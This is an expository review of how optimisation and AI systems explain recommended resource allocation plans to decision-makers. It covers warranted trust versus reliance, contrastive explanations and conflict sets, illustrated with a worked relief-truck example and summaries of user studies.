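# Explaining AI-recommended resource allocation plans so that decision-makers trust them for good reason

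## What is a recommended allocation plan, and when is trust in it justified?

An allocation plan assigns limited resources to places, people or tasks. It may send relief trucks to villages or divide a country's stock of medicines among its clinics. Many planners still work out such plans by hand or in spreadsheets, but increasingly a computer system recommends the plan and a person, the operator, approves, changes or rejects it. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies and identified coordinating tasks and resources as one of four main areas of work. The operator rarely has time to redo the calculation, and nobody could redo it by hand for a large plan. Approving the plan therefore means trusting it to some degree, and designers add explanations in the hope of giving operators good reason for that trust.

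### From forecast to plan

Many of these systems work in two steps. First, a model trained on past data estimates unknown quantities, such as how much of a medicine each clinic will need. A second program then uses these estimates to work out who should get what. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (2025), which applies this method to hospital rosters, calls it "predict-then-optimize" and warns that errors in the forecast can lead to a poor plan.

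The second program is usually a solver, which searches for the plan that scores best on an objective within a set of constraints. The objective is the quantity the solver tries to maximize or minimize, such as the number of people reached. A constraint is a limit the plan must satisfy, such as the number of trucks. A plan that satisfies every constraint is feasible, and a feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan scores better. An optimal plan is therefore best only for the given objective, constraints and estimates.

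Sierra Leone uses such a system nationwide to divide free medicines for pregnant women and young children among public clinics and hospitals (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*). Each quarter, a forecasting model uses the facilities' consumption records to estimate the likely spread of demand for every product at every facility. A solver then divides the central stock to minimize expected unmet demand, the units that patients ask for and do not get. National and district planners can override the result. In 2023 the government tried the system in five randomly selected districts, where consumption of the allocated products was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been under the old procedure.

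The choice of objective mattered a good deal. Chung and colleagues point out that a solver can reduce the number of facilities that run out of stock, a seemingly natural aim for a medicines agency, by sending nothing to a few of the busiest ones and stocking the rest well. No sensible operator would approve that plan, even though it would be optimal for that objective.

Other systems use a policy instead of a solver. A policy is a rule, often learned from data, that fixes what to do in each situation. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in disease control, includes a system called Eva, which allocated scarce COVID-19 tests at 40 entry points on the Greek border. A solver works from a written objective and constraints, whereas a learned policy may link situations to actions through thousands of trained numbers that no one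 can read as reasons.

### Ten trucks, four sites

Suppose a relief coordinator has 10 trucks and must serve each site fully or not at all. North needs 6 trucks and reaches 300 people. East needs 5 and reaches 240, West needs 4 and reaches 200, and South needs 3 and reaches 120. Let N, E, W and S each equal 1 if the site gets its trucks and 0 if it does not. The whole problem is then to make

300N + 240E + 200W + 120S

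as large as possible while keeping

6N + 5E + 4W + 3S ≤ 10.

Any three sites together need at least 12 trucks, so no feasible plan serves three. There are six possible pairs.

| Pair | Trucks needed | People reached | Feasible with 10 trucks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North + East | 11 | 540 | No |
| North + West | 10 | 500 | Yes (optimal) |
| East + West | 9 | 440 | Yes |
| North + South | 9 | 420 | Yes |
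| East + South | 8 | 360 | Yes |
| West + South | 7 | 320 | Yes |

Even the weakest pair reaches more people than North alone, so the best plan is North plus West, which reaches 500 people. The coordinator can check this by hand, but 40 sites would give more than a trillion combinations, too many to check that way.

### Why a plan is harder to judge than a prediction

Someone can check a prediction that North holds 300 people by counting them, but the choices in a plan depend on one another. The plan serves West even though serving East would reach 40 more people. Facts about East alone can't explain that choice, because it depends on North taking six trucks and leaving four. The coordinator therefore can't approve sites one at a time. The same problem arises in hospitals, where *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that an appointment, a monitor or an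 outreach call for one person can delay service for another. A fair assessment has to count those delays as well as the benefit to the people served first.

No one sees how the rejected plan would have turned out, either. If the trucks go to North and West and reach only 430 people, the coordinator doesn't know how many they would have reached in East and West that day. Chung and colleagues faced this problem on a national scale. Clinics record the medicines that patients receive but not the patients who leave without any, so the researchers had to use consumption as a stand-in for unmet demand. They could estimate the system's effect because eleven other districts kept to the standard procedure that quarter, but an operator who approves a single plan has no such comparison.

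The plan can also be optimal for numbers that are out of date. If families have left North and only 200 people remain, North plus West reaches 400 people, while East plus West would reach 440. The solver still found the best plan for the numbers it received. East plus West is the better choice whenever the true figure for North is below 240, and knowing that the original plan was optimal for its inputs would not help the coordinator notice this.

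Research on explainable AI has mostly dealt with predictions, which are easier to explain than allocation plans. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) notes this focus and adds that researchers know far less about what makes one optimal solution easier to understand than another.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is the operator's belief that the system's recommendations are good enough to act on. Reliance is whether the operator follows them. The two often differ. A coordinator who doubts the plan may sign it anyway because the convoy leaves at six, and one who trusts the system may still overrule it to keep a promise to East. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through people's decisions, and they warn that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

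Overreliance means following a recommendation that the operator should have changed or rejected, such as North plus West when it is based on the stale count. Underreliance means changing or rejecting a recommendation that the operator should have followed. For example, if the counts are sound and the coordinator swaps North for East, 60 people go without supplies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is an action, not a feeling, and traces both concepts to Parasuraman and Riley, who called them "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997.

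Trust in a system is justified when it rests on evidence of the system's reliability and rises or falls with that evidence. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a causal version of this idea, called warranted trust. Trust is warranted if it comes from what the system can actually do, so that a change in the system's ability would change the trust. Trust that comes from an attractive interface is unwarranted, because users would go on trusting the recommendations if they got worse but the interface stayed the same. By the same reasoning, distrust is a good result when the system is unreliable.

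This is why more trust is the wrong goal. If eight of a system's ten plans are sound, a coordinator who approves all ten would score very well on any trust questionnaire but would also put two bad plans into action. An explanation that led the coordinator to approve all ten would have done harm, even if the coordinator felt satisfied.

High reliance is just as hard to interpret. In Sierra Leone, Chung and colleagues compared the system's allocations with what planners sent out and found an overlap between 0.89 and 1, where 1 would presumably be a perfect match. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it measures decisions, but the overlap could be the same whether the planners had checked every line or none. The rise in consumption separately suggests that following the system was a good choice on average, but it doesn't show whether planners would have noticed a quarter in which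 it wasn't.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection to this whole vocabulary. They argue that matching trust to reliability presupposes a known right answer and a settled description of the problem. They imagine a hiker in a storm whose software recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the software about distance, but distance was the wrong criterion for choosing a path in a storm.

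Such cases are common in relief work. For example, headcount may be a poor objective if South has had no delivery for a week. Benk and Sokol accept that the usual notion of justified trust works for well-defined problems, so their objection only limits where it applies. Jacovi and colleagues already offer part of the remedy by insisting on naming exactly what a person trusts the system to do, which they call a contract. A coordinator can have excellent reasons to believe that North plus West is the best plan for the stated numbers, but almost none to believe that the numbers or the objective fit the actual situation.

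### Who needs an explanation, and of what

People other than the coordinator also have questions. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles around an optimisation system and argues that each needs a different explanation. The table applies these roles to the relief trucks.

| Role | In the relief example | What the explanation must help with | A typical question |
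|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The agency that designed or commissioned the system | Checking that the model fits the real operation | Do these truck limits match what the depot can send? |
| Operator | The coordinator | Judging whether the plan will work and how easily it could fail | Does the plan survive if the road to North slows down? |
| Affected party | People at East and South | Judging fairness and finding a way to contest the result | Why did we get nothing, and what would change that? |
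| Oversight body | An auditor or a government regulator | Holding the agency to its rules | Does the plan disadvantage a protected group? |

Anyone with access to an optimisation model can read its objective and constraints, whereas the workings of a neural network are hidden. Aydın and colleagues say that researchers and practitioners have often assumed this transparency is enough, and they reject that assumption. Their standard example is the shadow price, the amount by which the objective would improve if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. A shadow price is very useful to an analyst, but a nurse who wants to know why she got the night shift can't use it until somebody explains which resource ran short and how that affected her.

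Complaints that recommended plans are hard to explain predate the current wave of AI. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) remarked in *Explainable Planning* that linear programming, a thoroughly understood method for optimising under limits, still gives results that are hard to explain without "appealing to authority". They add that people generally don't want the algorithm's steps retold in plain language. Someone who asks why wants knowledge that they think the system has and they lack.

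The truck problem shows this. All of its mathematics is in the two lines printed above, but a resident of East can't learn from them why the agency counts people and ignores how long they have waited. Nor can the coordinator learn where the figure of 300 came from or how old it is. They need to know these things to decide whether to trust the plan.

Explaining the calculation may also leave out its purpose. Aydın and colleagues consider an agency that holds back supplies after a disaster in case a second one follows. The reserve may be prudent, but it can look like neglect to survivors without clean water, especially if nobody has told them when and on what conditions the agency will release it. They need a justification of the rule, which a report on how the solver applied it won't provide. The paper is a call to action built on illustrative cases, so it makes the need for different explanations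 plausible but doesn't measure whether tailored ones improve decisions.

The people at East will probably never see the software, so they trust or distrust the coordinator and the system together. Ferrario and Loi (2022) reach a similar view about doctors and patients in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They doubt that explanations add to a doctor's justified trust in a medical AI, and think explanations are more likely to support the public's trust in the doctor and the AI as a pair. On their account, the public can trust the pair only if it trusts the doctor not to trust the AI completely. If the same holds for relief work, a coordinator's readiness to overrule the plan is part of what gives the affected people reason to accept it.

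### Does explanation produce justified trust?

Much of the literature assumes that explanations build trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) collects many statements of this assumption and names it the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis. The experiments it cites do not support the hypothesis as a general rule, since some found that explanations increased trust while others found no effect or a decrease. The paper suggests that an explanation might fail to raise trust because the person already trusts the system fully, cannot understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system, or sees from the explanation that the system has a fault.

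That last possibility is a failure only if the aim was to raise trust. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that explanations can help people recognise wrong outputs as well as right ones, and that work that aims to increase trust neglects the wrong outputs.

Recent experiments disagree on whether explanations raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations in a task where software searches for good settings by trial. Scores on a trust questionnaire rose with every format; for explanations written as rules, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) used scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue robot, and found no significant difference in trust between people who received an explanation and people who didn't. The different tasks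 may account for the disagreement. Both results concern stated trust, which can rise or stay flat whether decisions get better, get worse or don't change.

Kästner and colleagues argue, more cautiously, that an accurate explanation can give a person good grounds for believing that a system works properly, whether or not the person trusts it more as a result. Their theoretical argument is persuasive, but it does not show whether operators under pressure will accept those grounds and act on them. The claim that explanation produces justified trust should count as a hypothesis until someone has tested it on decisions.

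A simple test with the relief trucks could give coordinators two recommendations for North plus West, one based on this morning's count and the other on a count from before the families left, with an explanation that gives the date of each count. The hypothesis passes if these coordinators approve the sound plan and change the stale one more reliably than coordinators who saw only the plans.

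## How does a system compare its plan with the user's alternative?

A coordinator who receives the plan North plus West will probably want to know why East gets nothing. The coordinator has a particular alternative in mind, so praising the plan isn't enough. A contrastive explanation compares the two plans to answer the question "why this plan and not that one?" To produce one, the system usually works out the best version of the alternative and scores it.

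The comparison depends on what the user is contrasting the plan with. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an old story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. His answer explained why he robbed banks and not something else, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all. "Why not East?" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean "why isn't East in the plan?" or "why does West get the trucks and not East, with North served either way?" The first question has a proper answer, but the second asks for a plan that needs 11 trucks, so there is no feasible alternative to compare.

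### From a question to a second plan

The system can answer the first version in four steps.

1. It turns the question into a requirement. The coordinator wants to see a plan that serves East, so E must equal 1.
2. It adds the requirement to the problem. The objective and the limit of 10 trucks stay as they were.
3. It runs the solver again. East takes five trucks and leaves five, which is enough for West or for South but not for both. East plus West reaches 440 people and East plus South reaches 360, so the solver returns East plus West.
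4. It compares the two plans. West is in both. The new plan gives up 300 people at North and gains 240 at East, so serving East costs 60 people.

The coordinator can now decide whether East is worth that trade-off. Someone who promised East a delivery yesterday might well accept it. Krarup and colleagues therefore describe the exchange as a negotiation, in which each answer may prompt another question. The user may accept the original plan, adopt one of the alternatives or reject all of them, and the system cannot tell which has happened.

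A new requirement can only rule plans out, so no alternative the coordinator names can beat North plus West unless North plus West wasn't the best feasible plan. Solvers can miss the best plan because, on large problems, they often stop at a time limit and return the best one found so far. Krarup and colleagues tested a solver with 840 randomly generated questions in three standard test domains, and on the harder problems many of the answers were better than the original plans. In one warehouse problem, a random question led to a plan about 85 time units shorter than the original, which took about 256. The solver failed to answer 86 questions in the time allowed. Testing an operator's hunch is therefore an easy way to look for a better plan when the solver may have stopped early.

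*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends the same idea to systems that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities. It also adds a way to prove that no plan can satisfy a requested alternative, because a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions a system would need to answer, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three short animations of plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and planes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and 157 of them were "why" questions. The instructions for the last two animations probably encouraged "why" questions, because they told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan. But participants could ask anything about the first animation, and 65 of their 67 questions about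 it were also "why" questions.

The table groups the questions by the requirement each one adds. In the relief examples, the plan also sets the order and times of deliveries.

| Question | Number asked | Requirement for the new plan | Relief example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | Leave the action out | Why serve North? |
| Why this action and not that one? | 35 | Keep the plan up to this point, then take the other action | Why does the first convoy go to North and not to East? |
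| Why isn't this action in the plan? | 17 | Include the action | Why not East? |
| Why at this time? | 14 | Move the action into a stated period, or keep it there | Why doesn't West get its trucks before noon? |
| Why in this order? | 10 | Reverse the order | Why does West have to wait for North? |

The other 17 questions fell outside the scheme. Some asked how the system worked, for example, and a few were about the animation.

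In the truck problem, the new requirement is a single equation. Krarup and colleagues worked with sequences of timed actions, where adding a requirement takes a little more work. To force an action into the plan, their system makes the action set a marker when it happens and adds that marker to the goals. Any solver for that kind of problem can then be used on the modified version. In their warehouse example, the robots Jerry and Tom have two pallets to move. The original plan takes 20 minutes and has Jerry carry both, although Tom passes close to the second. If a user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up, the system finds a plan in which he does, which takes 23.5 minutes.

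A solver can also include a required action without making it useful. When the question was why Tom doesn't prepare a certain shelf, the new plan had Tom prepare it but otherwise changed little. The plan took 23 minutes, and the user's suggestion looked pointless. Krarup and colleagues also wrote a stricter version of the requirement, in which the action must contribute to one of the goals, and the resulting plan took 29 minutes. It isn't obvious which version a user would consider a fair test of the suggestion.

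People who use optimisation software at work ask similar questions. For *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* (2024), Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues worked with DecisionBrain, a French company whose software assigns tasks to mobile workers and plans their routes. A client noticed that a worker passed close to a task without doing it, and asked the company, "Why is Ellen not performing task 27 just after task 17?" Staff had to study the schedule before they could reply. With the researchers' system, the client picks a question template and fills in the names, and the system writes the answer, usually fast enough for interactive use. The researchers tested its speed but not its effect on users. Templates ensure that the system can interpret every question, but they limit what people can ask. A language model could accept freer wording and phrase the comparison, though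 it could also get the comparison wrong.

### How close should the alternative be?

Often several plans satisfy the new requirement, and the system has to choose which one to show. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, let the solver choose by maximising

α × (quality of the new plan) − β × (number of changes from the original plan).

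The weights α and β set how much each part matters. For the relief trucks, let N′, E′, W′ and S′ describe the new plan in the same way that N, E, W and S describe the old one. The solver then maximises

α(300N′ + 240E′ + 200W′ + 120S′) − β(zN + zE + zW + zS),

where each z counts a change at one site. For North, zN must be at least N′ − N and at least N − N′. The solver loses points for every z, so it keeps them as small as it can, and zN ends up as 1 if North's treatment changes and 0 if it doesn't.

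The weights make no difference for "Why not East?" because East plus West is both the best plan that serves East and the one with the fewest changes. They matter for "Why serve North?", which belongs to the most common type of question in the table. For this question, the system requires N′ = 0. East plus West reaches 440 people with two changes, dropping North and adding East. West alone reaches 200 people with one change. Their scores are 440α − 2β and 200α − β, so the solver picks East plus West unless β is more than 240 times α, meaning that avoiding one change counts for more than reaching 240 people.

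A large β gives a shorter explanation, and Zehtabi and colleagues worry that long lists of changes would frustrate users and that a very different plan would seem implausible. But in this case the short explanation misleadingly suggests that dropping North would lower the total by 300 people, when the true drop is 60 because East could use the trucks. A large α avoids this by showing the strongest alternative to the recommended plan. That seems better for someone who has to approve the plan, because any recommendation looks good next to a weak alternative.

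The choice of weighting matters more often in some kinds of problem than in others. The researchers tried both weightings on 100 questions in each of four kinds of problem. The two weightings produced plans with the same quality and the same number of changes for 67 of the 100 questions about filling a shared storage room, but for only nine of the 100 about vehicle routes.

The system must also decide how much of the comparison to show. Zehtabi and colleagues distinguish an abstract explanation, which gives only the difference in quality, from a full explanation, which lists the changes and how much each contributes to that difference. For East, the abstract explanation is "60 fewer people", and the full one is "North loses 300, East gains 240".

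### Do people accept the plan more readily?

Zehtabi and colleagues ran two user studies with a total of 247 people. In the first, 207 computer science students imagined themselves in two or three of four situations: sharing a storage room, dividing up tasks, seating guests at a wedding or routing delivery vehicles. In the storage situation, for example, the participant was Tal, one of seven people sharing a room with 55 units of space. The plan left out Tal's bed, the item Tal valued most, which would take up 25 units. Each plan was optimal for the group, but the researchers had made sure that it was bad for the participant, who would then have something to complain about.

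Participants rated their satisfaction with the plan and their wish to complain, both from 1 to 5. The researchers then supplied the question "Why is my bed not included in the optimal solution?" and one of three answers. The first was a bare apology, "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated." The second, abstract answer said that total utility would decrease. The third, full answer listed what everyone would lose. Including the bed would add 4 points but push out items worth 17, a net loss of 13. Participants then gave both ratings again. Each cell in the table shows satisfaction first and the wish to complain second.

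| Situation | Before any answer | After the apology | After the abstract answer | After the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage room | 1.52 / 4.32 | 1.58 / 4.11 | 2.20 / 3.79 | 2.77 / 2.97 |
| Dividing tasks | 1.79 / 3.82 | 1.63 / 4.00 | 2.70 / 2.67 | 2.59 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 4.42 | 1.40 / 4.15 | 2.18 / 3.77 | 2.54 / 3.42 |
| Vehicle routes | 2.14 / 3.89 | 2.04 / 3.64 | 2.63 / 3.29 | 2.92 / 2.85 |

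The apology did very little, so the explanations helped because of their content, not just because people got a reply. Average satisfaction still stayed below the midpoint of 3 everywhere, which is reasonable for people who hadn't got what they wanted. The evidence is weakest for dividing tasks, the situation closest to allocating crews. The overall test of whether the three answers had different effects fell just short of significance in that situation, with p = 0.08 for satisfaction and p = 0.07 for the wish to complain.

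Neither rating measures trust or a decision. The wish to complain is closer to behaviour, but participants only imagined the situation, and did so as people affected by the plan, not as operators. A weaker wish to complain is desirable if the complaint would have been unfounded, as it was here. But if the plan were based on an outdated headcount, the same explanation might discourage a complaint that would have exposed the mistake.

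The second study, with 40 people, compared contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, which state what would have to be different for another plan to be recommended. In the storage situation, the wish to complain fell to 3.05 after the contrastive explanation and to 3.81 after the counterfactual one. This difference was significant, but there was no significant difference for wedding seating. Zehtabi and colleagues also conclude that contrastive explanations raise satisfaction more, but their analysis found no significant difference in satisfaction in either situation. In the storage situation, people who saw the contrastive explanation agreed more strongly that it let them know how trustworthy the system was (3.32 against 2.24). We can't tell whether they were right, because the study never varied how trustworthy the system was.

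Krarup and colleagues put people in a position more like an operator's. Twenty volunteers imagined that they worked in the warehouse and questioned the 20-minute plan, which was optimal, for as long as they found it useful. All of them could see the plans that resulted from their questions, and for half of them the software also highlighted the differences and the costs. These ten asked 5.1 questions on average, compared with 3.7 in the other group, and their median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5, compared with 3. Because both groups received comparisons, the study provides some evidence about how to display them but little about whether they help. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a test on 20 independent scores, so the analysis probably counted each person's several answers separately. The study measured satisfaction with the explanations, and nobody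 had to approve or reject a plan. Some participants still wanted to know the reason for a decision, not only its consequences.

A later study did include a group that couldn't ask questions. Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, built a system that schedules a home battery and four appliances over a week in which the price of electricity changes every hour. They recruited 128 people online and showed them schedules for two fictional users, Alice, who works days, and Bob, who works nights. The system presented its schedules as optimal, and the researchers included no deliberately bad ones. Sixty-three participants had to ask at least five questions about each schedule by adding requirements, such as a different time for the washing machine. They then saw the old and new schedules side by side with the difference in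 cost. The other 65 saw only the recommended schedules.

Those who asked questions were more satisfied with the schedules, scoring 5.72 against 5.34 out of 7 for Alice and 5.63 against 5.02 for Bob. Both differences were significant. They also found the schedules slightly easier to understand, but that difference was not significant for either user. So they liked the schedules more without clearly understanding them better, at least by their own account. Each question took about two minutes of computing on average, and the median participant who asked questions spent 55 minutes on the study, against 15 in the other group. At that speed, a coordinator about to send out a convoy might have time for only one or two questions.

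### Defending a share to the person who gets it

Tal's full explanation is essentially that other people would lose more than Tal would gain. That may satisfy a planner, but Tal still has no bed in storage. *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a system that appeals to the person's own interest instead. The system divides tasks among team members, and it answers an objection by showing that the person's preferred alternative would leave them no better off in the end.

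The system compares its plan with the user's alternative by simulating a negotiation. It makes the first offer, and if anyone rejects it, the team members take turns proposing the remaining allocation that is best for them. A member rejects an offer if they expect to do better by continuing to negotiate. The system works backwards from the last possible offers to find an allocation that everyone would accept, and it recommends that one. Zahedi and colleagues call the result fair, meaning that each person would see it as fair to themselves, not that it is socially just.

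Real team members may still object, because they know how much effort a task takes them but can only guess how much it takes others. In one example, two workers share five projects, and the system gives the second worker projects 2 and 5. This worker underestimates how much effort the projects would take the colleague and asks to do only project 5. The system simulates a new negotiation that starts from this proposal and uses the true effort each project would take each person. It shows the worker that the colleague would refuse and that, after a few more offers, the worker would end up with at least as much work as in the original plan. The worker sees only the part of the negotiation that bears on the objection, not a full list of how much effort each project takes each person.

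Zahedi and colleagues tested the idea on students in three imagined situations: cooking a restaurant meal, dividing up a class project and writing a research paper. Most participants thought the system's allocation was fair. In the first two situations, which involved 38 people, those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5. For the class project, the negotiation scored 4.4 for being convincing, a complete list of costs scored 3.4, and a bare statement that others wouldn't accept the alternative scored 2.8. But the negotiation was the hardest to understand, at 3.8. For the restaurant meal, it tied with the list of costs at 4.0 for being convincing. In the third situation, 40 graduate students had no other explanations to compare, and those who objected to the allocation found the negotiation only moderately convincing.

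These ratings come only from the minority who objected, so the sample is small. Every participant judged the system's own allocation, and none saw one that was wrong or deliberately skewed. It is therefore unclear whether people would have called a worse allocation unfair, or whether the same style of explanation would have persuaded them to drop a sound objection. The method also assumes that the system knows everyone's true costs. If it has underestimated one worker's burden, it will produce an equally tidy negotiation from the wrong numbers. The method suits a team sharing out work better than villages competing for supplies, because East already gets nothing and its residents can't plausibly be told that they might have done worse.

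An explanation might also affect how well people carry out the tasks they are assigned. Lavender, Abuhaimed and Sen (2023), in *Relative Effects of Positive and Negative Explanations on Satisfaction and Performance*, studied this in teams of one person and one software agent, with the agent assigning the tasks. They compared positive explanations, negative explanations and no explanation, and measured the person's performance as well as stated motivation, satisfaction and trust. Performance is a stronger measure than a rating, but it wouldn't show whether people can recognise a bad assignment, because someone can do an unsuitable task diligently.

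### What the comparison takes for granted

The method works only if the operator thinks of an alternative worth asking about. Most of the studies removed that difficulty. Zehtabi and colleagues supplied the question, Zahedi and colleagues offered a short list of alternatives, and Liu and colleagues required at least five questions per schedule. Only the volunteers in the warehouse study could stop whenever they liked, and at least one stopped after a single question. A coordinator with no reason to doubt North may never ask about it.

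The system scores both plans with its own model, so its answer can be wrong even when the user asks the right question. Suppose the system still has the old count of 300 people for North, where only 200 remain. A coordinator who asks "Why not East?" is told that East plus West would reach 60 fewer people than the recommended plan, when it would actually reach 40 more, and so has more reason to approve the wrong plan.

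An optimal plan scores at least as well as every alternative on the system's own numbers, even if those numbers are wrong. The operator can therefore predict the result before asking for the comparison, and the result gives no good reason to trust the numbers or the objective. The size of the gap is still informative because it shows how much worse the alternative is by the system's measure.

The full explanation gives the operator some chance to notice the error. "North loses 300" contains the outdated figure, which a coordinator who has heard about the departures may recognise, while "60 fewer people" leaves it out. This is a better argument for the full explanation than its higher satisfaction scores, but none of these studies tested whether operators notice such errors.

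Krarup and colleagues describe a drilling project in which users first asked general questions to check that the model was correct, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it. This order is sensible because comparing two plans assumes that the model is sound. An operator who receives a finished system may start with the comparisons and never check the model.

The smart-home study gives a small real example of what such checking can find. To keep the problem simple, Liu and colleagues had left out the rule that the dryer should run after the washing machine. Several participants who had spent most of an hour comparing schedules pointed out the omission. They presumably knew the rule from doing laundry, because the comparisons showed only cost differences and every alternative schedule came from a model without the rule.

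## How can a system show which limits shaped the plan and what would change it?

Some questions ask about a plan that isn't feasible, so the system has no second feasible plan to compare with the recommended one. For example, a coordinator may ask why the trucks can't serve both North and East. Serving both would take 11 trucks (6 plus 5), and there are only 10. The system can still identify the requirements that can't all be met: "serve North", "serve East" and "use at most 10 trucks".

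Together they form a conflict set, a smallest group of requirements that cannot all hold at once. If the coordinator gives up any one of the three, the other two are compatible, so the set shows which requirements are open to negotiation. It also shows the underlying numbers, so someone who knows that North's supplies would fit in five trucks can see that using that number would remove the conflict.

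### Finding a conflict set

Suppose the coordinator also asks for South, which makes four requirements. A simple procedure called the deletion filter removes them one at a time and checks whether the rest still conflict.

1. Without South, the others still clash, so South stays out.
2. Without North, East fits within 10 trucks, so North goes back in.
3. Without East, North fits within 10 trucks, so East goes back in.
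4. Without the truck limit, the agency could serve both sites, so the limit goes back in.

North, East and the truck limit remain. Each check only has to establish whether any feasible plan exists, not which one is best.

A problem can have several conflict sets. If the coordinator asks for all four sites, the truck limit clashes with North and East (11 trucks), with East, West and South (12), and with North, West and South (13). Dropping North or East would still leave three sites that need at least 12 trucks, so showing the coordinator only the first conflict set would be misleading. The number of conflict sets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so on a large problem the system has to choose which to show.

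### From a conflict set to a graph of reasons

Conflict sets can also explain why a feasible alternative lost. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, present a method called X-MILP that does this. It works on problems with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some choices must be whole numbers, as in the truck problem. X-MILP takes the user's question, turns it into a requirement, and adds another requirement that the alternative must score at least as well as the recommended plan. For "Why not East?" the system then has to satisfy

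E = 1,

6N + 5E + 4W + 3S ≤ 10,

300N + 240E + 200W + 120S ≥ 500.

The answer to the coordinator is that no plan with 10 trucks can serve East and still reach 500 people. These three requirements form a conflict set because they can't all be met together, but any two of them can.

Solving the problem again, as in the earlier comparisons, would also have shown that the best plan with East reaches 440 people. X-MILP doesn't compute that plan. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the figure out on purpose because they think numerical comparisons make poor explanations. But a coordinator who has promised East a delivery needs the figure, since the conflict set would be the same whether the shortfall was 6 people or 60.

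On larger problems a conflict set can contain many constraints, and a plain list of them is hard to follow. X-MILP uses templates to turn each constraint into a sentence, then links any two constraints that involve the same decision to form a "graph of reasons". In the worked example, a project with 30 activities and four shared resources takes 43 time units, and a user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The templates cover three kinds of reason: an activity must be completed, one activity must finish before another starts, or a resource is scarce at a certain time because of certain other activities.

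The graph is always connected. Separate pieces would have no decisions in common, and the requirements in each piece could be met on their own because a conflict set contains no smaller conflict. All the requirements could then be met together, but they conflict. An expert still has to write the templates and the translations of questions for each new type of problem. A language model could describe the graph in prose.

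Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how long the explanations take to compute. For 11,520 questions about project schedules, the median was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to find a schedule. Times for auction problems were less predictable. In one class with 100 or 200 bids, an explanation took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as solving the problem.

The researchers also tried to find the smallest conflict set, since a set from which nothing can be removed may still be larger than another. This took about 40,000 times as long on average, and in about 70% of cases the ordinary solver had already found a set of the same size. They measured only computing time and set size, not whether users can follow the graphs.

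### When nothing satisfies the request

Planners need conflict sets most when no feasible plan exists. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (Povéda, Strahl and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for this situation from Airbus and the Belgian university KU Leuven. It assigns about 20 teams to between a few dozen and a thousand activities with fixed start times, over a period of 6 to 24 hours. Each activity needs one suitable team, no team can do two activities at once, and the objective is to use as few teams as possible. If someone falls ill or a task overruns, there may be no way to cover every activity, and an ordinary solver may report only that the problem is infeasible.

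The prototype describes the conflict set in words and shows a chart in which as many activities as possible have a team. The rest appear in a row labelled "Unset". The planner can then restore a workable schedule in three ways:

- **One conflict at a time.** The planner relaxes a requirement in the conflict set, and the system looks for another conflict until none is left.
- **All conflicts together.** The system proposes a correction set, a smallest group of requirements whose removal makes the rest feasible. The planner can accept part of it and ask for a new proposal.
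- **By priority.** The planner makes the activities optional and gives each a weight, and the solver keeps the set with the highest total weight.

The relief truck example shows why the planner has to make this choice. If the coordinator asks for all four sites, one correction set contains only the truck limit. The others are pairs of sites, such as East and South, whose removal leaves North and West. Removing the truck limit means finding eight more trucks, so it may not be the smallest concession even though it is a single requirement.

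On test schedules based on historical data, the prototype took an average of 0.60 seconds to explain a conflict in a six-hour schedule and 1.13 seconds in a 24-hour one. The average conflict set had 10 constraints in both cases, which may be too many for a planner in a hurry. Povéda and colleagues write that showing conflicts "builds trust in the system", but they measured only computing time and the length of explanations, and were still planning their user studies.

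They also point out that planners may keep some rules in their heads, and a conflict set can't include a rule that nobody has entered. TUPLES, the EU project that funded the work, also produced conflict-based explanations for diverting Airbus flights, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

### What is one more truck worth?

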